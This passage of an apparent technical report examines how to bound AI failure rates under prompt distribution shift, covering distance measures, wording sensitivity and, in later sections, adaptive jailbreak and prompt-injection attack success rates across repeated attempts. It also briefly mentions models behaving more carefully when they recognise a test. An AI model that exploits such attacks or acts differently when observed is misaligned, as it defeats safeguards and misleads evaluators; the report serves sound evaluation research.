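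Slices produced by an algorithm need particular care. In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) group benchmark questions by how similar a model's predicted answers are. For each benchmark and model, they try every number of groups from 2 to 20 and keep the number that gives the most compact and clearly separated groups. Fitting groups to each model suits their aim of checking whether an average score represents that model's performance across a benchmark. It suits setting a radius less well, because the method selects for groups that are far apart, and because two models tested on identical prompts could receive different radii. It is also unclear what a new draw from these groups would be, whereas a new hospital or a new year is easy to picture.

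Uzunoğlu and colleagues also ran their analysis with fixed groups based on the text of the questions and got broadly similar results for the benchmarks. An evaluator could check in the same way whether the radius depends much on the grouping method.

Defining slices differently can change results a lot, even when the slices have the same name. Salem and colleagues first defined difficulty by the tested model's own confidence, then repeated their experiment using another model's confidence.

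| Model | Trials over the 10% limit, difficulty from its own confidence | Trials over the 10% limit, difficulty from another model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 47% | 31% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 36% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 15% | 39% |

Gemma has the fewest violations under the first definition and the most under the second. The test mix contained the same excess of "hard" questions in both versions, so the difference comes from which questions counted as hard.

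### The same prompt in tests and in use

A ball of prompt distributions covers changes in what people ask. It doesn't cover changes in how the system responds to the same prompt. Let ℓ_test(z) and ℓ_use(z) be the chances of failure on prompt z in a test and in use. For any deployment distribution Q inside the ball,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell_{\text{use}}]=\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell_{\text{test}}]+\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell_{\text{use}}-\ell_{\text{test}}].$$

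The worst-case score limits the first term on the right but not the second. If the chatbot fails two percentage points more often in use than in the evaluation at every number of typing errors, a worst-case score of 12.8% limits the failure rate in use to 14.8%.

One possible cause is test awareness. Language models sometimes write during an evaluation that they are being tested, and a model that recognises a test may behave more carefully in it than in ordinary use. An evaluator can treat this as a shift in the input if the input includes everything the model receives, such as instructions, file names and the style of the task, because test prompts then contain cues that real prompts lack.

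Comparing slices from the same test can't measure a shift of this kind, because every slice contains the cues and the distance between slices in that respect is zero. The deployment distribution differs from all of them in the same way, so it isn't exchangeable with them, and adding more languages or sites from the same test would not help. The evaluator could instead grade a sample of real conversations, or run the same tasks with and without the cues. Tests that differ in how realistic they look could also serve as slices, although the most realistic one may still differ from actual use.

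Changing the instructions around a question can have a similar effect. To measure this, Salem and colleagues set Qwen3-4B's confidence threshold for a 10% error limit using a default prompt template, then kept that threshold while asking the same science questions with two other templates.

| Template | Errors among answered questions | Share of questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 7.3% | 87% |
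| Formal academic wording | 7.8% | 90% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 20.3% | 67% |

An evaluator who had tried only the default and formal templates would have seen a difference of half a percentage point. The reasoning template raised the error rate by 13 points, 26 times as much. With only one distance from a fixed reference, there is a 50% chance that the next will be larger, so a miss is unsurprising. But multiplying the observed difference by two or three would still have given a radius far too small to cover the reasoning template. After Salem and colleagues set a new threshold with examples from that template, errors fell to 6.7%, but the model answered only 36% of the questions.

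### Evidence from replication projects

Jin and colleagues offer the most extensive evidence here that measured differences can help predict unmeasured ones. They used two projects in which many laboratories repeated the same psychology experiments. Together, the projects included 680 studies at 65 sites, testing 25 hypotheses. For each hypothesis, Jin and colleagues took every pair of sites and tried to predict the result at one from the result at the other. They could use all the data from the first site, but only the participants' characteristics from the second, such as age, gender, education and income.

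They divided the difference between two sites into covariate shift (a difference in people's measured characteristics) and conditional shift (a difference in results among people with the same measured characteristics). Even with a correction for covariate shift, prediction intervals that should have contained 95% of results at the second site contained fewer, and sometimes fewer than intervals with no correction.

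The size of the covariate shift was more useful. Jin and colleagues measured it as the typical difference between two sites in the average of each characteristic, in standard deviations. They measured conditional shift in standard deviations of the unexplained part of the result. On these scales, covariate shift was larger than conditional shift for most pairs of sites. Both shifts tended to be larger when one site was outside the United States than when both were inside it. Intervals that allowed for a conditional shift as large as the covariate shift reached 95% coverage for most hypotheses.

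To explain the pattern, Jin and colleagues propose a model of random shift in which the population consists of many small groups that differ in both measured and unmeasured traits, and each group's share rises or falls independently. Every average then moves by a similar amount relative to its own standard deviation, so researchers can use the averages they can measure to estimate roughly how far the others have moved. This is a symmetry between variables, whereas slice benchmarking assumes symmetry between populations.

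An AI evaluator who has unlabelled prompts from a pilot could apply the idea. Suppose the pilot prompts differ from the test prompts by 0.1 standard deviations across a set of features, and reweighting the test results to match the pilot gives a failure rate of 9%. A pass-or-fail result at that rate has a standard deviation of about 29 percentage points. Allowing for an equally large conditional shift adds 0.1 × 29 = 2.9 points, for a limit of about 11.9%. Jin and colleagues also suggest scaling the allowance to the desired confidence, for instance by 0.75 times the quantiles of a normal distribution. At 95% confidence the multiplier is 1.47, which raises the limit to 13.3%. The calculation is an illustration, because nobody has yet shown in these data that the pattern holds for AI systems.

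The comparison with worst-case methods is less encouraging for slice benchmarking. Jin and colleagues also built intervals from a KL-divergence ball of distributions, with a radius calibrated on data. These intervals reached the target coverage too, but they were much wider. A worst-case method has to allow for the most damaging conditional shift of a given size, and the shifts between laboratories were less damaging than that.

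The laboratories were also trying to run identical experiments, and in one project the organisers had invited sites where they expected the original result to hold. Jin and colleagues limit their conclusions to settings like this. Their counterexample is a change in recruitment, such as moving from university students to middle-aged participants. Releasing a medical chatbot to the public after testing it with doctors would be a similar change, as would the arrival of attackers who choose prompts to cause failures.

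### Shifts larger than the radius

The effect of too small a radius depends on how much slack the method has. In *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions*, Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues (2026) compute intervals for the effect of an intervention in a new population. The intervals are valid for every population within a chosen radius of the original one. In a six-variable simulation of lung cancer, they set the radius to 0.2 and drew 100 populations with shifts of size 0.5. Their tighter type of interval contained the true effect in only 30% of cases, but in all cases when they raised the radius to 0.5.

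A looser type of interval still worked at the radius of 0.2, but it was 7.6 to 17.2 times as wide, depending on the effect. At a radius of 0.5, its width was more than ten times the typical size of the effects, which makes it useless in practice. So if an evaluator's worst-case score holds despite a poor radius, the bound may simply be very loose.

Felekis and colleagues also tried to choose the radius from data. They used measurements from urban streams to predict how tree cover would affect dissolved oxygen at Fanno Creek, which they had left out of the original data. Their rule selected the non-zero radius that made the adjusted original data most similar to the creek observations. Increasing the radius made this fit worse, so the rule selected the smallest option, 0.2. The actual distance was 1.165, and none of the tighter intervals contained the value they were meant to cover, although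 all the intervals at a radius of 2 or more did.

Fit was the wrong criterion here, because a larger radius protects against more shifts but reduces accuracy for any particular one. The distance of 1.165 came from a variable the researchers had observed in both places, so measuring the distance directly would have given a suitable radius. This supports using measured distances, although this one relied on data from the target.

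Knowing the direction of a shift can matter as much as knowing its size. Bouyamourn tested this with data from 75 Tennessee schools in an experiment on smaller classes. In each simulation, he drew 40 schools at random as candidates for a new experiment and treated the other 35 as the places where the policy would apply. He then made those 35 more disadvantaged, mainly by raising their shares of minority pupils and pupils receiving free lunches. He used each method to choose schools from the 40 candidates, then compared the average effect in the chosen schools with the effect in the shifted ones.

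| Average error, in test-score points | No shift | 1 standard deviation | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust selection, given the direction | 0.40 | 1.22 | 2.21 | 2.61 |
| Selection of typical schools (k-median) | 0.37 | 3.83 | 6.95 | 8.97 |
| Stratified sampling | 2.58 | 1.75 | 4.15 | 6.11 |
| Random selection | 1.63 | 4.18 | 7.30 | 9.12 |

Robust selection had the lowest error at every shift above zero, but Bouyamourn gave only this method the true direction of the shift. He notes that researchers would not normally know this direction, and he leaves the case of a wrong direction for future work.

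Felekis and colleagues tested wrong directions in a simulation with two variables. With the correct direction, a radius of 0.2 was enough to cover both effects they studied. Without any direction, the tighter interval missed one of them, and they needed a radius of at least 0.5 to cover both. When they specified a shift of the right size in the opposite direction, the adjusted estimate was worse than the unadjusted one. The interval still contained the true value, but only because their method widens it when the user specifies a larger shift.

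The chatbot example shows how a slightly wrong direction can lead an evaluator to underestimate the failure rate. Suppose the evaluator expects future users to resemble phone-app users even more strongly than the current pool does, and therefore considers only shifts from the pool towards the phone-app slice and beyond it. At a distance of 0.5 in this direction, 24% of prompts have no errors, 51% have one and 24% have two, and the failure rate is 12.9%. The actual population is at the same distance, but 30% of its prompts have two errors, and its failure rate is 13.6%. The full ball gives a worst-case failure rate of 16.0%, which is higher than the actual rate but allows for the mistake about direction.

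## Measuring distance between prompts

In the chatbot example, the ground cost was simply the number of typing errors, but real prompts also differ in topic, length, tone and language. An evaluator has to combine all these differences into one number. That number should have a unit people can interpret, and prompts that are close together should have similar chances of failure. The usual candidates are edit distance, distance between embeddings and distance between a model's internal states, but none meets both requirements.

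*DRO-InstructZero* (Li, 2025) uses distributionally robust optimisation to search for good instructions. Its ball contains different weightings of tasks, so the method does not need to measure the distance between two texts. The radius is a constant 0.1.

### Edit distance

Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. It is easy to understand when counted in words, since a radius of 2 allows an average of two changed words per prompt. To compare prompts of different lengths, *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) divides the count by the average length of the two prompts.

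Edit distance can put a question much closer to its opposite than to a paraphrase, because one word can reverse a question while many harmless rewordings change far more words. In *SAGE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite a test in which GPT-4o chose the most plausible continuation of a sentence about 90% of the time. When "will" became "will not", so that the least plausible continuation was correct, its accuracy fell to 9%. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) asks models whether to bring a dog or a watercolour in from the rain first, and one paraphrase of that 28-word prompt takes 18 word changes.

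### Distance between embeddings

An embedding model, or encoder, turns a text into a list of numbers called an embedding, and is trained to give texts with similar meanings nearby embeddings. Evaluators often compare two texts by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction, and use 1 minus the similarity as the distance.

Encoders tend to capture topic better than small logical details. For example, many would probably place "Answer using exactly eight words" closer to "Answer using exactly nine words" than to "Avoid using any number of words other than eight", although only the last means the same as the first. Encoders are also sensitive to changes in wording that preserve meaning. In *PTEB* (2025), a test of encoders, paraphrasing the texts lowered the average score on 18 of 20 datasets.

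A cosine distance of 0.05 is hard for most people to interpret, but an evaluator can compare it with the distance produced by a familiar change, such as paraphrasing. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) compares short written explanations of what parts of a language model respond to. Paraphrases of an explanation had an average similarity of 0.945 (a distance of 0.055), while explanations from different explainer models had an average similarity of about 0.853 (a distance of 0.147). Changing the explainer therefore moves the text about 2.7 times as far as paraphrasing does.

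This translation depends on the distance formula. If the evaluator scales the embeddings to length 1 and measures the straight-line distance between them, the same similarities give a ratio of about 1.6. Straight-line distance is safer because cosine distance can violate the triangle inequality, which the evaluator needs to add a radius for sampling error to a radius for shift.

The ground cost also depends on the encoder. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) used text queries to rank components of a language model and checked whether paraphrased queries gave the same ranking. For one type of description, the rank correlation was 0.35 with a small encoder and 0.84 with a larger one.

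### Distance inside the model

A language model computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token (a word or part of a word) at each layer. An evaluator can give the model two prompts and measure the distance between their hidden states at a chosen layer, usually at the last token. In principle, this distance reflects the differences between the prompts that affect the system under test.

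The last token's hidden state also reflects the answer the model is about to give. "What is the capital of France?" and "Which city is home to the Louvre?" test different facts but have the same answer, so their hidden states may be close together in a late layer. Adding "Reply in a full sentence" to the first question could change its hidden state more than switching to the second question would, although it still tests the same fact.

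Distance between hidden states is meaningful only within one layer of one model. A developer who retrains the model therefore needs a new radius, and two systems can't share one. This loses a main advantage of measuring inputs instead of outcomes. Outside evaluators also often can't see a commercial model's hidden states.

### Equivalent prompts with different results

The Lipschitz bound requires nearby prompts to have similar chances of failure. Paraphrases are a natural way to test this, because a good measure of meaning should place them close together.

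Cao and colleagues built an early test of this kind, RobustAlpacaEval, from 100 everyday requests and ten paraphrases of each. GPT-4 wrote the paraphrases, and people checked and corrected them. A model's score was the estimated probability that a GPT-4 Turbo judge would prefer its answer to one from GPT-4 Turbo. Llama-2-70B-chat, an open model from 2023, scored 32.23% on the original requests, 54.86% with the best phrasing of each request, and 9.38% with the worst. The best and worst scores differed by 45.48 points.

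The worst phrasing differed from request to request, so no single style of writing produced the 9.38%. The gap also grows with the number of phrasings tested, averaging 16 points with two and 45 with eleven. Some of it could be noise in the answers or the grading.

Cao and colleagues then looked for a quick way to identify the worst phrasing and found none. Models rarely had the same worst phrasing, even within the Llama family, where the overlap was 2%. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, was about as likely to rise with performance as to fall. A small network trained on Llama-2-7B-chat's hidden states did little better than chance at picking the better of two phrasings. When the researchers asked models to choose between their own best and worst phrasings, the most accurate model chose correctly 59% of the time.

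Fu and Barez (2025), in *Same Question, Different Words*, measured distance instead for the same requests and found that it was weakly related to the loss in performance. They used the hidden states at layer 20 of 40 in Llama-2-13b-chat and scored the answers with a separate reward model. On average, the worst paraphrase was further from the original request than two paraphrases of a request were from each other. The rank correlation between this distance and the loss in performance was 0.36, so distance accounts for only about 13% of the variation in ranks.

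The comparison of distances is weakened because GPT-4 drafted all the paraphrases but not the original requests, so the originals may lie apart from every paraphrase, good or bad. It would be fairer to compare the worst paraphrase's distance from the original with the other paraphrases' distances from it. The correlation is also across different requests, so it doesn't show that an evaluator could use distance to find the worst of ten phrasings of the same request.

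### Newer models

More recent models are still sensitive to wording, though the degree depends on the task and the test. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, short questions that specified how many words the answer should have. A program counted the words in each answer. The table gives the share of answers with the correct length for the 11 models in the main analysis, with "eight" standing for the required number. The edit distances were calculated from the wordings for this report.

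| Wording | Word edits from the first row | Correct length |
|---|---|---|
| Answer using exactly eight words | 0 | 49.5% |
| Do not fail to answer using exactly eight words | 4 | 50.1% |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly eight words | 6 | 46.9% |
| Never use more or fewer than eight words | 6 | 40.8% |
| Do not use more or fewer than eight words | 7 | 39.0% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than eight | 7 | 28.9% |

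Performance tends to fall with edit distance here, but two wordings at a distance of seven differ by ten points. An awkward double negative has no clear effect, while another roundabout wording lowers performance by more than 20 points. Wording also changes which model looks best. Claude Opus 4.8 came first with the plain instruction and fifth with "Use no word count except" followed by the number.

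In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found that small edits can lower accuracy more than large ones. They changed the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks and recorded the largest drop in accuracy for each type of change. Word-level changes, such as typing errors and extra spaces, lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by up to 6.5 points on average, and paraphrases lowered it by up to 0.4. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the drops were up to 9.3 and 5.7 points. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and may have made the questions clearer, which would make the models seem less sensitive to paraphrasing than they are.

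Results from Romanou and colleagues give more support to the chatbot's ground cost. When they added more and more typing errors to prompts for two large open models, accuracy fell fairly steadily. Adding line breaks or quotation marks had more erratic effects. Counting one kind of change may therefore give a usable distance when the evaluator expects that kind of change.

Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, trained a small model to write paraphrases that keep a question's meaning but lead to wrong answers. They trained it against a small Qwen model, and its paraphrases also worked on GPT-5. Among factual questions that GPT-5 had answered correctly, 9.9% failed after one paraphrase, and 26.0% failed on at least one of five. If every question had the same independent 9.9% chance of failing on each paraphrase, about 41% would fail on at least one of five, so some questions are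 evidently much closer to failure than others. Length and grammatical complexity did little to distinguish harmful paraphrases from harmless ones.

Other tests find much less sensitivity. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* compares four models' choices on 262 prompts with their choices on paraphrases that had passed checks on meaning, and detects no statistically reliable shift. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from rigid grading, which can mark a correct answer wrong because of its format. On one science test, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across 12 prompt templates was 28 percentage points under the usual automatic scoring and half a point when a language model judged the answers.

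Grades on individual questions can change even when the average is stable. When Hua and colleagues had people grade a sample of the answers, the verdict on 27% of questions changed at least once across the 12 templates. This matters for a worst-case score because an adversary can choose a different wording for each prompt. Rigid grading is also a less convincing explanation for the word-count results, since those prompts specify the length of the answer.

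### Why a perfect measure of meaning would not help

Suppose a distance measure captured meaning perfectly, so that any two prompts asking for the same thing were at distance zero. An adversary could then replace every prompt with its most damaging paraphrase, even at a radius of zero. The worst-case score would be the failure rate on those paraphrases, and no finite Lipschitz constant could describe the system.

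In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) reworded 500 problems from each of three benchmarks, with an average of about 20 versions per problem, and tested eight open models. Phi-4 solved 93.4% of the school mathematics problems as written but only 38.2% under every wording. With the perfect measure, the model's worst-case failure rate at a radius of zero would be 61.8%, compared with an ordinary failure rate of 6.6%.

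Now suppose that rewording a prompt moves it a distance of 0.1. The worst-case score is 6.6% at a radius of zero, 16.6% at 0.01 and 61.8% at about 0.055. The score depends largely on the distance the evaluator assigns to a rewording, and the meaning of the prompts does not determine that distance.

The 61.8% may be too high, because a language model decided which rewordings kept the same answer, and Thakur and colleagues did not measure how well its judgments agreed with people's. One of their examples asks for the total thickness of four books. When given a version made up of questions, Phi-4 replied that it had too little information. The excerpt they print from that version gives none of the thicknesses, and Phi-4's reply was correct if the full version also leaves them out.

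### What this means for distances between slices

Slices have the same problems. Suppose two slices contain the same questions, but one uses the "exactly" wording and the other uses "Avoid using any number of words other than". An encoder might place them close together, but their failure rates would be about 50% and 71%. Conversely, the original and paraphrased prompts in *When Protection Overrides Consequences* can differ by many words with no detectable difference in what the models choose. Questions about cooking and astronomy would be far apart in any embedding, but a system might fail equally often on both.

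The evaluator can use pairs of slices to check the smoothness assumption. The Lipschitz constant L must be at least the gap in failure rates between two slices divided by the distance between them. The gap between the two word-count slices is about 20 points. If they are 0.05 apart, an invented figure, L must be at least 400 points per unit, because a smaller value would contradict the evaluator's own data. If the slices for different languages suggest a radius of 0.15, the Lipschitz bound then adds at least 60 points to the failure rate, so the bound is useless for most systems.

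### Adding the outcome to the ground cost

The evaluator can instead measure distance between graded prompts. Let y be 1 if the system fails on prompt x and 0 if it passes, and let d be any of the text distances. A simple ground cost is

$$c\big((x,y),(\tilde x,\tilde y)\big)=d(x,\tilde x)+\kappa\,|y-\tilde y|,$$

where κ is the cost of changing a pass into a failure or the reverse. The distance between two slices is now at least κ times the gap in their failure rates, however similar their texts are. With κ = 1, the word-count slices are at least 0.20 apart instead of 0.05. If every question that fails with "exactly" also fails with the other wording, pairing each question with its own rewording shows that the distance is at most 0.25.

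This corrects the distance between slices but causes a problem when the same distance defines the ball. As in Kimura and Tamano's method, the worst-case score is then the ordinary failure rate plus a term set by the radius, here ε/κ, up to 100%. The text distance still enlarges the radius, so when κ = 1, cooking and astronomy slices with a text distance of 0.15 would add 15 percentage points to the score even if the system fails equally often on both. It may be better to use the combined distance only to compare slices, and to keep a ball of prompts for the score.

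Another option is to use graded examples to learn which differences between prompts matter. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) does something similar with hidden states, using correct and incorrect answers to 817 questions, each in five phrasings. In the directions that best separated correct from incorrect answers, correctness accounted for 17 times as much variance as phrasing. But the phrasings differed only slightly, for example by putting "Simply put" before the answer. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), a direction learned from labelled examples separated two kinds of model behaviour almost perfectly on the original questions, but did only slightly better than guessing on paraphrased ones. A learned distance may therefore fail on the unfamiliar wording it is supposed to measure.

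Yu and colleagues also included the answer in the distance by measuring the hidden states of question and answer together. Paraphrases that led to wrong answers were further from the original pair than harmless ones were. This is partly a result of the method, since a wrong answer is usually a different text from the right one. The evaluator also has to run the system before calculating the distance.

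All of these methods need graded answers. If two slices both have failure rates near 10%, estimating the gap between them to within two percentage points at 95% confidence takes about 1,730 graded prompts per slice, or 17,300 for ten slices. Estimating it to within five points takes about 280 per slice.

The labels can't simply be reused for another system, because the same change affects models differently. In *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026), changing the forms of words in summarisation prompts improved Command R+'s performance by 23.6% and reduced Llama 3 8B's by 16.4%.

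Grading errors also affect the measured distance. In an example from *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), an AI judge changed its verdict on an agent's behaviour from unsafe to safe when "must not" in the policy became "is prohibited from". *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) reports consistently higher rates of harmful answers when the judge's instructions called it a "seasoned content safety specialist" than when they called it a "senior AI safety evaluator". An evaluator should therefore use the same judge and instructions for every slice and have people check a sample of its verdicts from each, since a judge that is stricter in one language would make that language's slice look further away than it is.

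## Whether the rule holds when an attacker chooses the prompts

The shifts discussed so far came from people who were not trying to make the system fail, but safety evaluators also have to plan for people who are. In a jailbreak, a user tries to get a model to produce something its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in an email, web page or file that an AI agent will read while working for someone else.

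The argument for using slice benchmarking here has three steps:

1. Differences between slices show how far prompts move from one population to another.
2. The worst-case score already assumes that they move in the most damaging direction.
3. An attacker can't do worse than the most damaging direction, so a radius measured from slices covers attackers too.

This argument is a reconstruction that nobody appears to have published in this form. The closest published argument is in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025). The paper matches particular kinds of distribution shift with particular safety problems and shows that some pairs have the same mathematical structure, so researchers can adapt methods for one to the other. It includes the worst-case formula over a set of distributions, but that formula works for a set of any size, so it can't justify a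 particular radius.

### The direction and the size of the shift

The second step is correct. The worst-case score already accounts for the most damaging distribution in the ball, so no attacker who stays inside the ball can exceed that score, however much they learn about the system.

An attacker can go outside the ball. The ball's radius is based on shifts that nobody chose in order to cause failures. The distance between Polish and English users' prompts, for example, reflects a difference in language. An attacker can type anything and selects prompts because they make the system fail, so that distance is poor evidence of how far an attacker will shift the prompts.

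Hostile prompts are not exchangeable with the slices, so the ranking argument does not limit the chance of a miss. The evaluator can multiply the slice distance by a factor k to allow for attackers, but the slices can't be used to determine how large k should be.

### How much hostile traffic a radius allows

Let P be the distribution of ordinary prompts and H the distribution of hostile ones, and suppose that a share α of all traffic is hostile. If the test set contains only ordinary prompts, the distance from the test set's distribution to the traffic is

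$$W\big(P,\,(1-\alpha)P+\alpha H\big)=\alpha\,W(P,H).$$

This holds for the Wasserstein distance of order 1 when the ground cost is a metric. Only the hostile share has to move, so the distance is at most α times W(P, H), and Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality shows that it can't be smaller.

Suppose the ground cost is 1 between a hostile prompt and an ordinary one, and 0 between two prompts of the same kind. The distance between two populations of prompts is then the difference between their hostile shares. *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models* (Li, Gaur and Aggarwal, 2026) uses the same identity for binary judgements about which of two answers is better. The paper's ball allows for errors in those judgements. Its radius is also an assumption, and the only limit on it is that every probability must stay strictly between 0 and 1.

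With this ground cost, a radius of 0.05 allows a hostile share of up to 5%. If a system never fails on ordinary prompts but fails on 40% of hostile ones, it fails on 2% of all prompts when 5% of its traffic is hostile. Its worst-case score is 5%, because the ball also contains populations in which every hostile prompt succeeds. Both figures are useful to a company that wants to know how many harmful answers to expect per million prompts.

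The attacker's prompts, though, all come from H. Their distribution is at a distance of 1 from the test distribution, which is 20 times the radius. The attacker succeeds on 40% of attempts, and the 5% score does not limit that rate. Raising the radius to 1 would include the attacker's distribution, but it would also include every other possible distribution of prompts. The worst-case score would then be 100% if the system always fails on even one prompt.

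If the ground cost puts hostile prompts closer to ordinary ones, the same radius covers more of them. At a distance of 0.1, a radius of 0.05 allows 50% of traffic to be hostile, and at a distance of 0.05 it allows all of it to be. Such distances are plausible for some attacks. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) distinguishes attack prompts that read like ordinary conversation from others that no user would type. But if every ordinary prompt has a failing prompt only 0.05 away, the worst-case score at that radius is again 100%, so the evaluator learns almost nothing from it even though the ball covers the attacker.

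### One attacker with many attempts

A failure rate over all traffic counts each prompt once. A determined attacker needs only one success and can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With p = 0.1%, this chance is 9.5% after 100 attempts and 63% after 1,000. A system that fails on one hostile prompt in a thousand may therefore look safe in a traffic report, even though a persistent attacker would probably succeed. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reports that sophisticated attackers succeed about half the time when they have 10 attempts. Under the formula, a success rate of only 6.7% per attempt would produce that result.

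Published tests of Anthropic's Claude models can be used to check the formula. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for one to 100 attempts, and VentureBeat gives results for Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), covers an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (2026), which reports its safety tests of those models, also gives the results for Opus 5 on coding tasks.

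| Model | Success per attempt | Attempts | Formula | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 25 | over 99.9% | 80% |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 200 | 99.6% | 67.5% |

The formula's estimate is too high in every row, and the error is largest when there are many attempts. One reason is that some tasks are much easier to attack than others. Suppose that 1% of harmful requests succeed on 10% of attempts and the other 99% never succeed. The average success rate is 0.1%, as before, but after 1,000 attempts on each request the attacker has succeeded on only 1% of the requests, compared with the 63% the formula gives. For a fixed average, differences between requests can only lower the share that eventually succeeds, but the risk can still be serious if the requests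 that do succeed are the dangerous ones.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, build these differences into a forecast. They assume that each request has its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution, which is a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1. If its two parameters are a and b, the share of requests that still haven't succeeded after many attempts is approximately

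$$\frac{\Gamma(a+b)}{\Gamma(b)}\,n^{-a},$$

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. Ten times as many attempts multiply the remaining share by 10 to the power −a. With a = 0.4, about 40% of the requests that resisted 100 attempts would also resist 1,000. If all requests had the same success rate, the remaining share would fall exponentially instead.

Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts. Their average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline. They warn that the fitted parameters are specific to the set of requests and may change if that set does, so the forecast is also vulnerable to distribution shift.

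They also found that the ranking of two attack methods can reverse with more attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one method was less successful than the other on a single attempt but more successful with 15. A score based on single prompts therefore can't show which method is the greater threat when an attacker is persistent, even if the score's radius is right.

### Learning from earlier attempts

The forecast by Feng and colleagues still assumes that attempts on the same request are independent. An adaptive attacker reads each reply before writing the next prompt. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* explains that the replies show the attacker where a defence holds and where it fails, whereas the prompts in a fixed set don't change in response to replies.

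If the i-th attempt succeeds with probability pᵢ after all the earlier ones have failed, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

Suppose an attacker's first attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, and each failure teaches the attacker enough to raise the next attempt's chance by 0.1 percentage points. The chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is then 73%, compared with 4.9% if each attempt's chance stayed at 0.1%. Measuring the first attempt's chance precisely would not distinguish the two cases.

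How much an attacker can learn depends on the system. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) describes a defence whose replies look like ordinary answers even when an attack has worked, so an attacker who sees only the replies can't clearly tell which attacks worked. In its fixed tests, the defence stopped 94% of injected instructions, and adaptive attackers weakened it only modestly. The adaptive attacks that succeeded changed the task or format of an answer, but none of 12 attempts to get an action authorised worked. The samples are small, and 12 failures are compatible with a true success rate as high as 22%.

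An attacker who learns also prevents the evaluator from computing distances between inputs before testing. The attacker chooses prompts based on earlier replies, so two systems will receive different prompts from the same person. The evaluator could treat a whole series of attempts as one input, but would then have to run the attacker against each system before measuring any distance.

### Fixed prompts and adaptive attackers compared

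Several studies from 2025 and 2026 have tested the same systems with fixed prompts and with attackers who adapt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Attack success rates were originally reported as near zero for most of the defences, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For two defences, fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time.

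CAISI's result for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is similar. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI staff and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for that model, the strongest of which succeeded 81% of the time. They developed these attacks on some tasks in a simulated workplace and tested them on others. The attacks also worked in three other environments, covering travel, messaging and banking. An evaluator might well have used these four environments as slices, but could not have foreseen from the differences between them under the old attacks that a new attack would work in all four.

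*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports smaller gaps. For one small open model, the highest attack success rate, averaged over several defences, rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On a second model the gap was 11.5 points. Some of the increase may come from the choice of cases, since the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 that the researchers had selected as vulnerable.

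*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), the largest recent comparison, tested three Claude models on 7,826 harmful requests. An attack counted as a success only if at least four of five AI judges from different companies agreed that the answer was harmful. Six fixed templates succeeded on 0.17% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Fable 5. An adaptive search succeeded on 8.5% of requests against Opus 4.8 and 5.0% against Fable 5.

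These rates have different units, because a search sends several prompts per request and a template sends one. Even if every template success had been on a different request, the six templates together would have succeeded on only 1.0% of requests for Opus 4.8 and 0.2% for Fable 5. The search usually succeeded within one or two rounds of revision.

Against the newer Fable 5.1, a family of one-shot attacks that used no feedback did nearly as well as the adaptive search, succeeding on 7.6% of requests compared with 8.8%. The same family had succeeded on only 0.4% of requests against Fable 5. Franco used a different attacking model in the later round, which may explain part of the increase. So a fixed test can miss a weakness simply because it lacks the right kind of prompt.

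Anthropic's system card shows how much a result can depend on the attacker's strength. The security firm Gray Swan ran a fixed benchmark of 1,804 prompt injections that people wrote in public competitions. It also ran two versions of an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each.

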